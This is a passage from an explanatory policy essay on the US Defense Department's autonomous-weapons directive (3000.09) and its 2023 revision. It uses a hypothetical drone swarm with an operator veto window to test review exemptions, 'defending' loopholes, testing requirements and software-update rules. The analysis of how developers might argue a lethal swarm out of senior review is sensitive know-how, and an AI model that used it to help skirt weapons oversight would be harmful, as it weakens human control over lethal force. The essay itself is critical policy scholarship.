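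The condition was probably limited to unmanned platforms because a pilot stays with the weapon when the radio fails, while a drone that loses its link is cut off from the only person choosing its targets. A drone that began selecting its own targets when the link failed lost its exemption and needed approval under paragraph 4.d.

The directive contained no equally specific rule for supervised weapons that lost communications. Weapons defending a ship or a base had little need for one because their operators were nearby. The omission mattered more for a veto-window swarm, which would have flown far from its operator and searched for targets that nobody had selected. Only general requirements applied, such as minimizing failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the directive listed lost communications among the causes of failure. The three officials would have had to decide whether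 the drones should abort when the link dropped.

### Was it a ban?

In a 2013 review, Human Rights Watch called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that paragraph 4.c(3), by allowing autonomous weapons to use non-lethal force, prohibited them from using lethal force, and it treated approval under paragraph 4.d as a waiver of that prohibition. The deputy secretary of defense could also waive most of the requirements for that approval in an urgent case, which Human Rights Watch called a loophole within a loophole. In a statement that May, Human Rights Watch (2013) went further, saying that the directive "for now" required a human to be "in-the-loop".

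According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), a coalition seeking a ban, the United Nations expert Christof Heyns similarly described the directive as "imposing a form of moratorium" on developing and fielding lethal autonomous weapons unless certain procedures were followed.

Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if its supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A veto-window swarm whose operator has three seconds for each picture might well meet that description.

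The *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), delivered at international talks on autonomous weapons, said that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such systems. American diplomats repeated this a year later in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016).

Some military officers had misunderstood this. Gregory Allen, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, collected examples in the 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. One was Colonel Marc Pelini, who said in February 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point. Allen wrote that Pelini was "simply wrong", because neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement.

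Pelini's mistake was especially striking because he was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a crewed base is close to the textbook case of what paragraph 4.c(2) exempts from senior review, yet he believed that policy forbade it.

Allen's other example is less clear-cut. General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, said in April 2021 that he thought a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another human, and that this was well within current policy. He was wrong if he meant that the directive always required it. But the exemption for supervised weapons did not cover weapons that selected people as targets, so a person had to select those targets unless senior officials approved the weapon.

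Allen and the diplomats have the better case on the wording. Paragraph 4.c(3) states that autonomous weapons "may be used" for certain non-lethal purposes, but it doesn't rule out other uses, and paragraph 4.d explains how to get approval for them. If lethal autonomous weapons had been banned, the three officials would have had to refuse every application or change the policy first. Instead, they could approve a weapon that passed a list of checks, though no such weapon was allowed without their approval.

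The claim about a human in the loop is even weaker, because paragraph 4.c(2) explicitly allows weapons that fire before anyone has approved the target.

But Human Rights Watch was right about the default. A program manager could not begin formal development of a lethal swarm that chose its own targets on the attack on his own authority. An operator had to select the targets unless the officials approved the system or the deputy secretary granted a waiver. Allen's statement that no such requirement existed is correct for the policy as a whole, which allowed these exceptions, but a manager without approval or a waiver still faced the requirement.

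The record of the review process could support either side. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organization had even tried, and took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was. From outside, ten years without anyone using the process looks much like a moratorium. But the record doesn't show that officials would have refused a good application. Developers may not have known how to apply, may have believed, as Pelini did, that the answer was no, or may have been content with semi-autonomous weapons, which needed no such review.

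Human Rights Watch stopped describing the policy as a moratorium. In 2013, it saw the policy as "voluntary self-restraint" that might not last. In 2023, it wrote that the revised directive kept the basic structure of the old one and did not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon. Its arms campaigner Mary Wareham told Breaking Defense that the new version was "not a policy of self-restraint".

### The 2017 amendment

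Human Rights Watch had also called the supposed ban temporary, because the 2012 directive had an expiry date. The Pentagon had to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. If it had lapsed, senior review would no longer have been required, and a lethal swarm would have been easier to develop.

On 8 May 2017, the Department of Defense issued an amended version of the directive. It called the changes "administrative", meaning updates to titles and references, but it also deleted the expiry date. According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon was still supposed to update or cancel directives within ten years under a general rule. The limits on supervised weapons, the rule on lost communications and paragraph 4.d kept their 2012 wording and stayed in force until the Pentagon replaced the directive in January 2023.

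## What did the 2023 revision change for supervised weapons?

The 2023 revision lets the military develop more kinds of supervised weapons without senior review. A supervised weapon no longer has to stay with the people it defends, and it can now defend drones and uncrewed boats. The launcher swarm in the invented case still needs approval from three officials. But a commander who sends some drones to protect the others could plausibly claim that the protecting drones don't need approval.

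| Rule | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | Human-supervised | Operator-supervised |
| Targets an exempt supervised weapon may attack | Anything except people | Materiel targets, meaning equipment |
| Defending a crewed base | Weapon at the base | Weapon at the base, or elsewhere and linked by a network |
| Defending a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | Weapon on board | Weapon on board, or elsewhere and linked by a network |
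| Defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | No exemption | Exempt if the weapon is supervised |
| Semi-autonomous drones that lose communications | Must not pick new targets | No specific rule |

The new name and the new wording on targets changed little. Scharre considers "materiel targets" a simpler way to state the old rule that a supervised weapon may target aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles but not people. The new phrase may be slightly narrower, because some non-human targets, such as bridges, probably don't count as equipment, but this makes no difference for a gun that shoots down missiles.

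Dropping the rule on lost communications also had a small effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact still doesn't count as semi-autonomous. The change matters more if a jammed drone loses track of the six launchers in the operator's chosen convoy and, because of a software flaw, selects a seventh. The 2012 text explicitly required a design that prevented this, while the 2023 text covers it only under the general duty to minimize failures.

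### What officials said about the revision

Michael Horowitz, who was running the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when the revision came out, told reporters that day that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. He also called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to bureaucracy, meaning the ten-year deadline for renewing directives.

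In its announcement of the revision, reposted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon also cited advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. The Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two in 2018, so the 2012 text assigned duties to an official whose post no longer existed. The Pentagon had also adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and Horowitz said he wanted the directive to include them.

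Horowitz (2025) gave a fuller account in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* after leaving the Pentagon. He wrote that people had misread the 2012 text in opposite ways. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many people inside it believed that policy prohibited autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine had also shown how electronic warfare can disrupt remote-controlled drones, which is a reason to want weapons that can fight without a radio link. Yet the exemptions the Pentagon added in 2023 cover only weapons that an operator can stop.

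The 2023 revision removed the need for senior approval for a team that wanted to put a supervised gun on an uncrewed ship. In 2012, that team would have needed three senior approvals before formal development and three more before fielding. The review itself still required these approvals in 2023, so "not a major policy change" is a fair description of the review, but a poor description of the change for that team.

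Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favors limits on weapons, told Breaking Defense he thought the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers". He was talking mostly about procedure, which the 2012 text left vague and the 2023 text spelled out.

### The four uses that skip senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 text lists four exempt uses:

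- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, with no mode in which their makers or users intend them to work autonomously.
- Supervised weapons that attack only equipment and protect crewed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks.
- Supervised weapons that attack only equipment and defend "operationally deployed" drones, robot boats or other uncrewed vehicles.
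- Autonomous weapons, supervised or not, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar.

The plain launcher swarm qualifies for none of the exemptions. It finds its own targets, so it is not semi-autonomous. It does not intercept an attack on a base or a ship, and its commander sent it to destroy launchers, not to protect other drones. It carries explosives, so the exemption for non-lethal force does not apply. The swarm therefore needs senior review, even with the veto.

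Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements, including realistic testing and a design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment. The 2012 text required weapons to finish their attacks within the time the commander intended, and the 2023 text added a limit on the geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography".

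### Defending a base or ship from a distance

Under the 2012 directive, the launcher swarm could not qualify as defense of a crewed aircraft, partly because its drones were not on board. The 2023 revision removes that obstacle by exempting "networked defense" of crewed platforms and allowing a weapon that protects a base to be located elsewhere.

The commander would still have trouble qualifying under the rest of the paragraph, which covers only "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Suppose a radar on a hill detects missiles flying toward a base and alerts interceptor drones parked 5 km away, while an operator supervises from a third place. These drones are exempt because they are intercepting an attack already under way. A swarm searching 100 square kilometers for parked trucks is not intercepting an attack. Destroying a truck that has just fired at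 the aircraft won't stop the missile already in the air, so the commander would have to argue that he was intercepting the next missile.

The meaning of "local" is also less clear than before. A weapon on a network can be far from what it protects, so the word presumably refers to where the weapon meets the attack.

Breaking Defense read the change as going further, reporting that the weapon "is still allowed to fire" if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams American networks just before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the system fires in error, as Patriot launchers did in 2003.

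This reading is hard to reconcile with the glossary. A weapon that keeps firing when nobody can reach it probably isn't supervised, like a swarm that keeps attacking after it loses contact, so it probably isn't exempt either. But a weapon that can't fire while the link is down would leave the base undefended whenever an enemy jammed the link. The directive does not explain how designers should deal with this.

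### Defending vehicles with nobody aboard

Paragraph 1.2.d(3), which had no equivalent in 2012, exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre explains that this lets the Pentagon put Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. He also points out that, oddly, the paragraph does not require local defense against a time-critical or saturation attack, as the directive does for weapons that protect crewed bases and platforms.

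So a supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only when it intercepts a fast or massed attack nearby, while one that protects an uncrewed boat only has to be "defending" it.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the wording left a lot vague. He told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" and that people could describe almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory as defensive. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies. Because someone might attack the dog, the Pentagon could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval. If the dog then wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks as long as it did not target people, even though the tanks would have people inside them.

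The new exemption makes armed robots easier to develop, although an operator would still have to be able to stop a robot dog's cannon. That requirement restricts how the robot fights more than which targets it may attack.

### Escorts for the swarm

Suppose the commander now wants to destroy an enemy radar station, which the operator has selected as the target. He sends 18 of his drones to attack it and six as escorts. Mobile launchers that can shoot down drones are hidden along the way. The escorts search for them and attack any that threaten the other 18, but each escort first reports its target to the operator, who has 20 seconds to veto the attack.

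The 18 drones are semi-autonomous because they attack only the station the operator picked. The escorts choose their own targets, so they are autonomous. Whether the escorts need senior review depends on whether they are "defending" the other drones, which may depend on what a launcher is doing when an escort attacks it.

If a launcher fires and an escort rams the missile in flight, the escort is defending the swarm on any reading.

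The case is more complicated if the launcher is 5 km away and its radar is tracking the swarm. A missile flying at the speed of sound would arrive in about 15 seconds, before the veto window closed. At 185 km per hour, the speed of the Israeli Harpy, the escort would take more than a minute and a half to reach the launcher, so it could stop later missiles but not the first.

The escort would therefore protect the swarm best by attacking early. For example, it might find a launcher parked under trees near the route with its radar off. If the escort waits until someone attacks, it will be too late to save the first drone. Attacking now would be sensible tactics, but it would closely resemble the launcher hunt that needs senior review.

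The argument that the escorts are exempt from review relies on a difference in wording. The Pentagon included "local defense" and "intercept" in the paragraph on crewed bases and ships but left them out of the next paragraph, on uncrewed vehicles. People who interpret rules usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. The flow chart that the Department of Defense added in 2023 to help programs decide whether they need review has a similar difference. Its question about crewed platforms and installations mentions time-critical or saturation attacks, and its question about uncrewed vehicles doesn't. An omission in both places is less likely to be a drafting mistake than an omission in one.

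The phrase "operationally deployed" also suggests drones on a mission, possibly over enemy territory, where launchers are among the main dangers. Air forces routinely attack air defenses to protect their own aircraft, so an officer could naturally describe the escorts as defending the other drones. The escorts attack only equipment and the operator can veto each attack, so nothing else in the paragraph would exclude them.

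**The argument that they need review.** An air-defense launcher threatens every drone within its range. If destroying a launcher always counted as defending the drones nearby, the commander of the plain launcher swarm could skip review by saying that each of his 24 drones was escorting the other 23. An exemption for defense would then cover one of the clearest examples of an offensive swarm. It would also be strange for the Pentagon to permit a more aggressive defense of a cheap drone than of a crewed ship. Defining "defending" a vehicle as responding to an attack on it avoids both problems.

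Horowitz's account fits this narrower meaning better. A rule that let autonomous drones hunt launchers without senior review would have been a major change, and he denied making one. In 2025, he described the exemptions as covering non-lethal systems and the kinds of systems that have protected bases and ships for decades. He wrote that the Phalanx gun needs no senior review because it is "purely defensive". An escort that flies ahead to destroy a truck whose radar is off is not purely defensive. But he was writing as a private citizen by then, and his summary omits the defense of uncrewed vehicles, so we can't determine from it what that paragraph means.

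The argument for review is stronger the less directly the escorts are responding to an actual attack. An escort that goes after a launcher already tracking or firing at the swarm is probably exempt. One that leaves the route to destroy launchers too far away to hit the 18 drones is hunting, even if its commander calls it defense. It is unclear whether an escort that attacks the silent launcher beside the route is exempt. The directive's wording favors an exemption, but the consequences of granting one are hard to accept, and a cautious developer would ask for the review.

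Two details could defeat the commander's claim before anyone argued about defense. The exemption covers "vehicles and/or vessels", but the directive calls things like missiles munitions. If the 18 drones crash into the radar station and explode, they may count as munitions, which would leave the escorts with no vehicles to defend. The claim is safer if the drones drop bombs and fly home. The Pentagon might also treat all 24 drones as a single weapon system whose purpose is to attack a radar station, which would be harder to describe as a system for defending vehicles.

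The escorts can't borrow the robot dog's excuse either. A drone that destroys itself in an attack is not acting in self-defense.

### Who decides whether a use is exempt?

The 2023 revision added a requirement that developers record why a weapon skips senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to a box for developers to check as they move a weapon through the acquisition system, which forces them to ask whether it needs review. To skip review, the escorts' developers would have to state in writing that they considered attacking a launcher to be a way of defending the other drones.

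The revision created the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, whose jobs include advising on whether a weapon requires senior approval. Its members represent the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. The group gives this advice when a military service or defense agency asks for it, but the directive does not require them to ask. The people who want the weapon may therefore be the first to interpret the word "defending."

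The flow chart could also be slightly misleading. Its question about uncrewed vehicles omits the words "operationally deployed", so a developer who relied on the chart alone might think the exemption covered any drone. The chart is only an aid, and the paragraph itself should prevail.

### The objections from Human Rights Watch and Harvard

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. They accepted that an exemption for intercepting sudden or massed attacks "may be legitimate", though they mistakenly said it was for semi-autonomous weapons. They objected that the Pentagon distinguished people from equipment mostly by relaxing the rules for attacking equipment, while still allowing weapons that target people if senior officials approved. They did not examine the exemption for defending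 uncrewed vehicles, which relaxes the rules for attacking equipment more than anything else in the revision.

Several of their other complaints were about small wording changes. An unnamed Pentagon official answered some of these at a briefing for campaigners on 30 January 2023.

One complaint was that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats had resisted in international talks. Human Rights Watch preferred "control" to "judgment" because it covers both the decision to stop a weapon and the physical act of stopping it. The official replied that the deletion was for "technical accuracy" and that people had kept asking how control differed from judgment.

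The distinction matters for a swarm with a veto window because the operator may correctly judge that a truck is civilian and still be unable to stop the drone. A few of the deleted phrases concerned losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers. Deleting these matters little, because the 2023 text still requires designers to guard against interference by such parties. But most of the deleted phrases were only "loss of control of the system", which could also describe a drone that its own operator can no longer stop.

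Human Rights Watch also worried about the new definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 text referred to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and the 2023 text refers to force "against" them. If a drone hits the right launcher and the explosion cuts the power line to a nearby village, the damage is unintended, but the drone used force only against the launcher. The official said the aim was to broaden the definition to include anything a weapon targeted that it was not designed to target. The 2023 definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so the power line could count, but only if the harm was serious enough.

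The Pentagon also replaced "shall" with "will" throughout the directive. Human Rights Watch objected that "shall" indicates an obligation and "will" only a prediction. The official said the department was following its style guide, which does tell writers not to use "shall".

A more important change was that the 2023 revision required testing and training to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon would work as expected against a real enemy, whereas the 2012 directive had required them to "ensure" it. Scharre, who is much more supportive of the policy, agrees that the new requirement is weaker. It may also be more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a drone's camera will classify every truck.

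The Pentagon also added an explanation of what it means to minimize failures. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but need not seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch answered that never engaging might be right for a weapon that lacks meaningful human control or that targets people. For the launcher swarm, the explanation could affect what the drones do when the radio link drops. A designer who wanted them to keep attacking could point out that an enemy could defeat the mission by jamming the link if the drones always aborted. But escorts built that way would probably no longer count as supervised, so they would lose any claim to an exemption.

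## How would an offensive swarm pass senior review?

The team building the launcher swarm would need six approvals from four officials, three before formal development and three more before fielding. Each time, the officials must verify seven things about the weapon. A veto window can help the team's case only if the team can show that operators can use it in time. The Pentagon has revealed almost nothing about any reviews it has held, so it is hard to judge how strict the officials are.

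The launcher swarm needs the review because the answer to each of the four screening questions in the 2023 flow chart is "no." No earlier approval covers it, and it fits none of the exempt uses. If the officials approve the swarm, the program continues through the normal process for buying weapons. If they don't, the chart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

### The four officials and their working group

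An offensive swarm must pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials must approve it each time. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

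The military service, defense agency or Special Operations Command that wants the swarm sends the request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which works for the under secretary for policy. The company that makes the drones can't apply. The directive sets no deadline for an answer, and the officials' silence doesn't count as approval, whereas the operator's silence during the veto window would let the swarm attack.

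The Autonomous Weapon System Working Group supports the officials in both reviews. Horowitz, who then ran the policy office, said that the group's job was to "put the paper package together" so that senior leaders could decide, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. Its members must be federal employees or service members on active duty, so engineers from the companies selling the drones cannot join. A team can ask the group in advance what problems the officials are likely to find.

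### What a team can do before it applies

A team can do a lot of work on a swarm before it needs senior approval to begin formal development. For the Pentagon's largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, a check of the basic design once engineers have shown that the main technology works. Two dozen cheap drones would probably be a smaller program.

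Research, prototyping and experiments don't need senior review, although the directive sets general standards for design and testing. Horowitz's 2025 claim that nothing in the directive regulates these activities is therefore a little too broad. The Swarm Forge experiment of January 2026, in which drones struck three simulated tanks, would have needed no senior approval even if the drones had picked the tanks themselves.

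Fielding begins when the Pentagon makes a weapon available for operational use, "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". This applies however the Pentagon bought the weapon, and even if officials still call it a prototype. If the 24 drones are in a warehouse, ready for a commander to use in war, the Pentagon has fielded them.

This line could become harder to draw. In an October 2026 letter, two officials described Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon effort to buy autonomous weapons. They wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions and exercises can take place before fielding, but on the most natural reading combat can't, because a drone that attacks a real enemy is in operational use even if the commander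 mainly wants to find out how well it works. So the launcher swarm would need all its approvals before it could produce any combat evidence.

The two officials also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Senior reviewers decide partly from documents, although those documents are supposed to describe realistic tests.

The directive is less clear about drones a company has already developed with its own money. It requires both reviews when a weapon is "to be developed and then fielded by DoD". That suggests the Pentagon could buy a finished swarm and put it through only the second review.

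### What the officials must verify

The officials check seven things in each review, but the two lists differ.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | The team has demonstrated this, along with careful and lawful use |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits people intend | Not a separate item |
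| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | Not a separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for new problems |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests cover realistic conditions, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operator training | Not a separate item | Training exists, and operators and commanders use it |
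| Controls and displays | Not a separate item | Trained operators can readily understand them |
| AI principles | Plans are in place to follow them | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

Only the first list covers limits on time and area and risks to non-targets, which both matter a great deal for a swarm that searches 100 square kilometers of land. If a finished commercial swarm could skip the first review, officials would never have to verify either point separately. They could still raise both, because the directive's general rules require limits on time and area, and the tests and legal review should show what else the drones might hit.

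**Human judgment.** The team has to explain which people make which decisions. It could rely mainly on the judgment of the commander, who chooses the area, the type of target and the length of the mission. Horowitz takes this approach to a future robotic aircraft that hunts enemy bombers. He thinks the commander provides the human judgment by authorizing the mission, even though nobody approves individual shots.

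The team could also rely on the operator's veto, in which case the officials should ask how often operators stop a bad attack. Before formal development, the team needs only a design that lets operators stop one, but before fielding it must have demonstrated that they can, presumably with ordinary operators instead of the engineers who built the system. A useful trial would mix civilian trucks in with the launchers and vary how many announcements arrive together. If operators stop nearly every bad attack when announcements come one at a time but only half when six arrive at once, the design may need a limit on simultaneous countdowns.

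To stay within limits on time and area, each drone needs a clock and a map of the search area, and it has to check both more than once. A launcher driving at 40 km per hour covers about 220 meters during a 20-second countdown, so it may leave the area between the drone's announcement and its dive. An enemy may also jam the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position.

If a drone can't finish an attack within these limits, it must end the attack "or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Silence doesn't count as input, so a drone that has lost its position must abort or wait for the operator's approval, even if the swarm normally works by veto. It can't announce the problem, wait 20 seconds and attack if she says nothing.

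**Risks to non-targets.** The officials assess the drones together with the plan for using them. They might accept a swarm in an empty desert but reject the same swarm near a town where construction companies park crane trucks.

The team would need many trials to get a good estimate of how often the software mistakes those trucks for launchers. Suppose the officials want 95% confidence that the drones misidentify fewer than one crane truck in 100. The team would need about 300 trials in a row with no errors, because drones with an error rate of exactly one in 100 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trucks without a mistake. It would need more trials to get separate estimates for night, fog, or trucks under camouflage nets.

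The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The team would have to test the software and the operator together, because she sees a picture from the same camera, and a crane truck that looks enough like a launcher to fool the software may well fool her too. Suppose the software is wrong about one crane truck in 100 and the operator misses one mistake in ten. The team might argue that the veto makes the software's mistakes less important, since only one crane truck in 1,000 would come under attack. That figure is right only if the trucks that fool the software are no more likely than others to fool her.

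**Failures.** A swarm can fail in ways that testing one drone won't reveal, and the directive requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior". Suppose a veto applies only to the drone that announced the target. The operator correctly vetoes an attack on a crane truck, then another drone finds the same truck and starts a new countdown. If she has a 90% chance of stopping each attack and six drones find the truck one after another, there is about a 47% chance that at least one attack goes ahead, even though every drone works as designed. Applying each veto to the whole swarm would mostly solve this, if the drones can recognize a truck that another drone has already reported.

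Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that he was "not terribly worried" about an American swarm going rogue, because armed forces are cautious institutions and their members' lives depend on weapons that work. That is a good reason to expect the Pentagon to catch faults that would endanger its own troops or make the drones miss, but there is less reason to expect it to catch the repeated attacks on the crane truck, which wouldn't hurt the people using the drones and might not show up in a test that counted only destroyed launchers.

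**Testing against an enemy.** To show whether the veto works, the tests must include realistic enemy tactics, such as jamming the radio link, covering the launchers, or building decoys. The enemy could also overload the operator by placing a dozen inflatable launchers in a field, which would start many countdowns at once. The decoys would waste drones, and the operator might miss a civilian truck while vetoing attacks on the decoys.

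**Controls and displays.** The directive requires the controls to make clear what the operator must do and what the weapon will do by itself. In a veto scheme, the most important fact on the screen is that the drone will attack if the operator does nothing. The countdown should show how long the operator has left to send a veto, which is less than the time the drone will wait because the signal takes time to reach it. If the signal takes one second, a veto sent half a second before the drone stops waiting will arrive too late.

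The operator also needs a clear way to deactivate the weapon. Stopping one attack doesn't deactivate the other 23 drones, so the team would probably need to provide a command that stops the whole swarm. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

**Operator training.** Officials must find that operators and commanders have adequate training and use it, and the service must certify that its operators have completed it. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, an operator may go weeks without seeing a mistake. Training could show her many more bad targets than a real mission would, so that she gets used to vetoing. Commanders need to practice too, because they decide how many drones to send and therefore how many countdowns she is likely to face.

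The department's general counsel helps coordinate a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before fielding, both covering all applicable American and international law, especially the law of war. Horowitz wrote that a weapon that couldn't be used in compliance with that law would fail. Passing doesn't make a swarm lawful to use everywhere, though. He told Schneider that separate rules govern the decision to use force, and that commanders and operators must still distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm.

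### How hard is the review?

Horowitz describes the review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", while Gregory Allen called the earlier version "incredibly rigorous" in his 2022 paper for CSIS. These descriptions can be reconciled. As Horowitz argues, the Pentagon should ask almost all of the checklist's questions about any weapon, but it is hard to find the evidence and persuade three very senior people to sign off on it.

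How much evidence a team needs depends heavily on the target. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that software can accurately identify ships and planes than individual people, and he considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest weapons to test because it could meet so many situations. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield. The launcher swarm falls somewhere in between because it has a narrow list of targets but looks for them on land, where civilian trucks also drive.

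A swarm's chance of passing also depends on its software. Horowitz told Schneider that a developer can now train an algorithm on a specific set of images, such as Russian tanks, and put it on a loitering munition that searches for them. He found it hard to imagine weapons built on large language models "surviving the Pentagon's own review process", partly because nobody has worked out how to test them for uses where mistakes can kill. A swarm that uses a language model to interpret the commander's spoken orders and a narrower program to recognize launchers would be easier to defend than one that uses a language model for both. The team would still have to show that the language model sends the drones to the right area.

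### When a software update needs a new review

Suppose the officials approve the swarm with its 20-second veto window, and the Army fields it. Enemy crews then learn to drive away faster, so the developers write an update that cuts the window to five seconds.

The radio signals still take two seconds in total, which leaves the operator three seconds to notice a picture that arrives alone, look at it and decide. Under the old window, her time per picture fell to three seconds only when six arrived together. If six arrive together now, she has half a second for each.

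The update doesn't automatically require a new senior review. A modified weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and the list doesn't mention how much time a person has to intervene.

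The engineers have changed only one number, but it is part of the rule that tells the drone when to attack, and it is hard to see why such a rule isn't part of the weapon's algorithms. A developer who wanted to avoid the review could still argue that nothing on the list has changed, because the drones look for the same launchers in the same places with the same recognition software. But the change looks substantial, because it cuts the operator's usable time from 18 seconds to three. If the officials approved the swarm because operators did well in trials with the longer time, those trials are very weak evidence of how operators would do with the shorter one.

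The directive is therefore better read as requiring a new review for the five-second version. The officials could remove any doubt by writing a minimum veto window into their original approval. Combatant commanders would then have to respect it, because the directive requires them to use weapons as approved.

Developers couldn't easily get around the rule by shortening the window one second at a time. Under the directive, the baseline for a modified weapon is the version the officials approved, not the previous update, so fifteen one-second cuts would add up to the same 15-second difference.

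A new target type is more straightforward, because targets are on the list. If the update lets the swarm attack fuel trucks as well as launchers, the developers should expect a new review. Civilians drive fuel trucks too, and the evidence about launchers wouldn't show that the drones could tell military fuel trucks from civilian ones.

The answer is less clear if the update adds a newer launcher mounted on a different truck. The new model may be covered if the officials approved attacks on mobile air-defense launchers in general, but it probably isn't if they approved only one model. Developers therefore have a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start, and the officials have a reason to demand evidence for everything it would cover.

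Some algorithm changes make the swarm safer, such as retraining the recognition software after it confuses a crane truck with a launcher. The fielding review requires engineers to show that they can correct such behavior quickly. They couldn't do so if every correction needed six new approvals, which may be why the directive requires a new review only for substantial differences.

Developers have to test an update even when it doesn't need senior review. Changes made after a weapon's first operational tests must go through appropriate checks to make sure they haven't weakened "critical safety features", which surely include the veto. Testers could find that operators no longer stop bad attacks within five seconds.

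The timing rules are also hard to apply to software updates. A substantially modified weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, but an update that takes two weeks to write may have neither a Milestone B nor a preliminary design review. The directive doesn't specify when formal development of such an update begins. A cautious team would ask the working group before starting.

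The old test results may also become unreliable if the enemy starts building much better decoys. The rule on new reviews applies only to modified weapons, so the Pentagon would have to rely on the monitoring that the fielding review requires, which is supposed to identify changes in the operating environment that could cause failures.

### What is publicly known about past reviews

In official statements to reporters, the Pentagon hasn't said how many senior reviews it has held since it revised the directive, which weapons they covered, or how long they took. The last official count, in the spokesperson's 2019 statement, was zero. Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that the Pentagon had granted waivers to those that were.

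The clearest sign that the Pentagon has used the process since then came in August 2023, when a senior official working on autonomy and AI told a reporter, "We have started that process", and said the rigor of the new version was "being put into practice". The official said the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The remarks could mean that a particular weapon was under review, or only that staff had begun to apply the new procedure. They don't show that anyone had approved or rejected a weapon.

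Other officials said less. That summer, Horowitz confirmed there were "lots of conversations" about different systems but wouldn't comment on any of them. In September, a spokesperson gave the same answer in writing. When DefenseScoop asked whether it was official policy never to confirm a review, the spokesperson had nothing to add.

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator drone program in August 2023, when reporters were already asking about reviews. That autumn, the opening statement at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing gave the program's goal as fielding thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The drones were supposed to be cheap enough to lose, and a speaker at Brookings (2025) recalled that they might operate individually or in swarms. If any had been designed to hunt like the launcher swarm, they would have had to pass both reviews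 within those 18 to 24 months.

Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. The distinction is fair because a drone can fly by itself and still attack only targets that an operator has picked. Replicator could have fielded thousands of drones like that without senior review. But her answer didn't rule out that some would choose their own targets.

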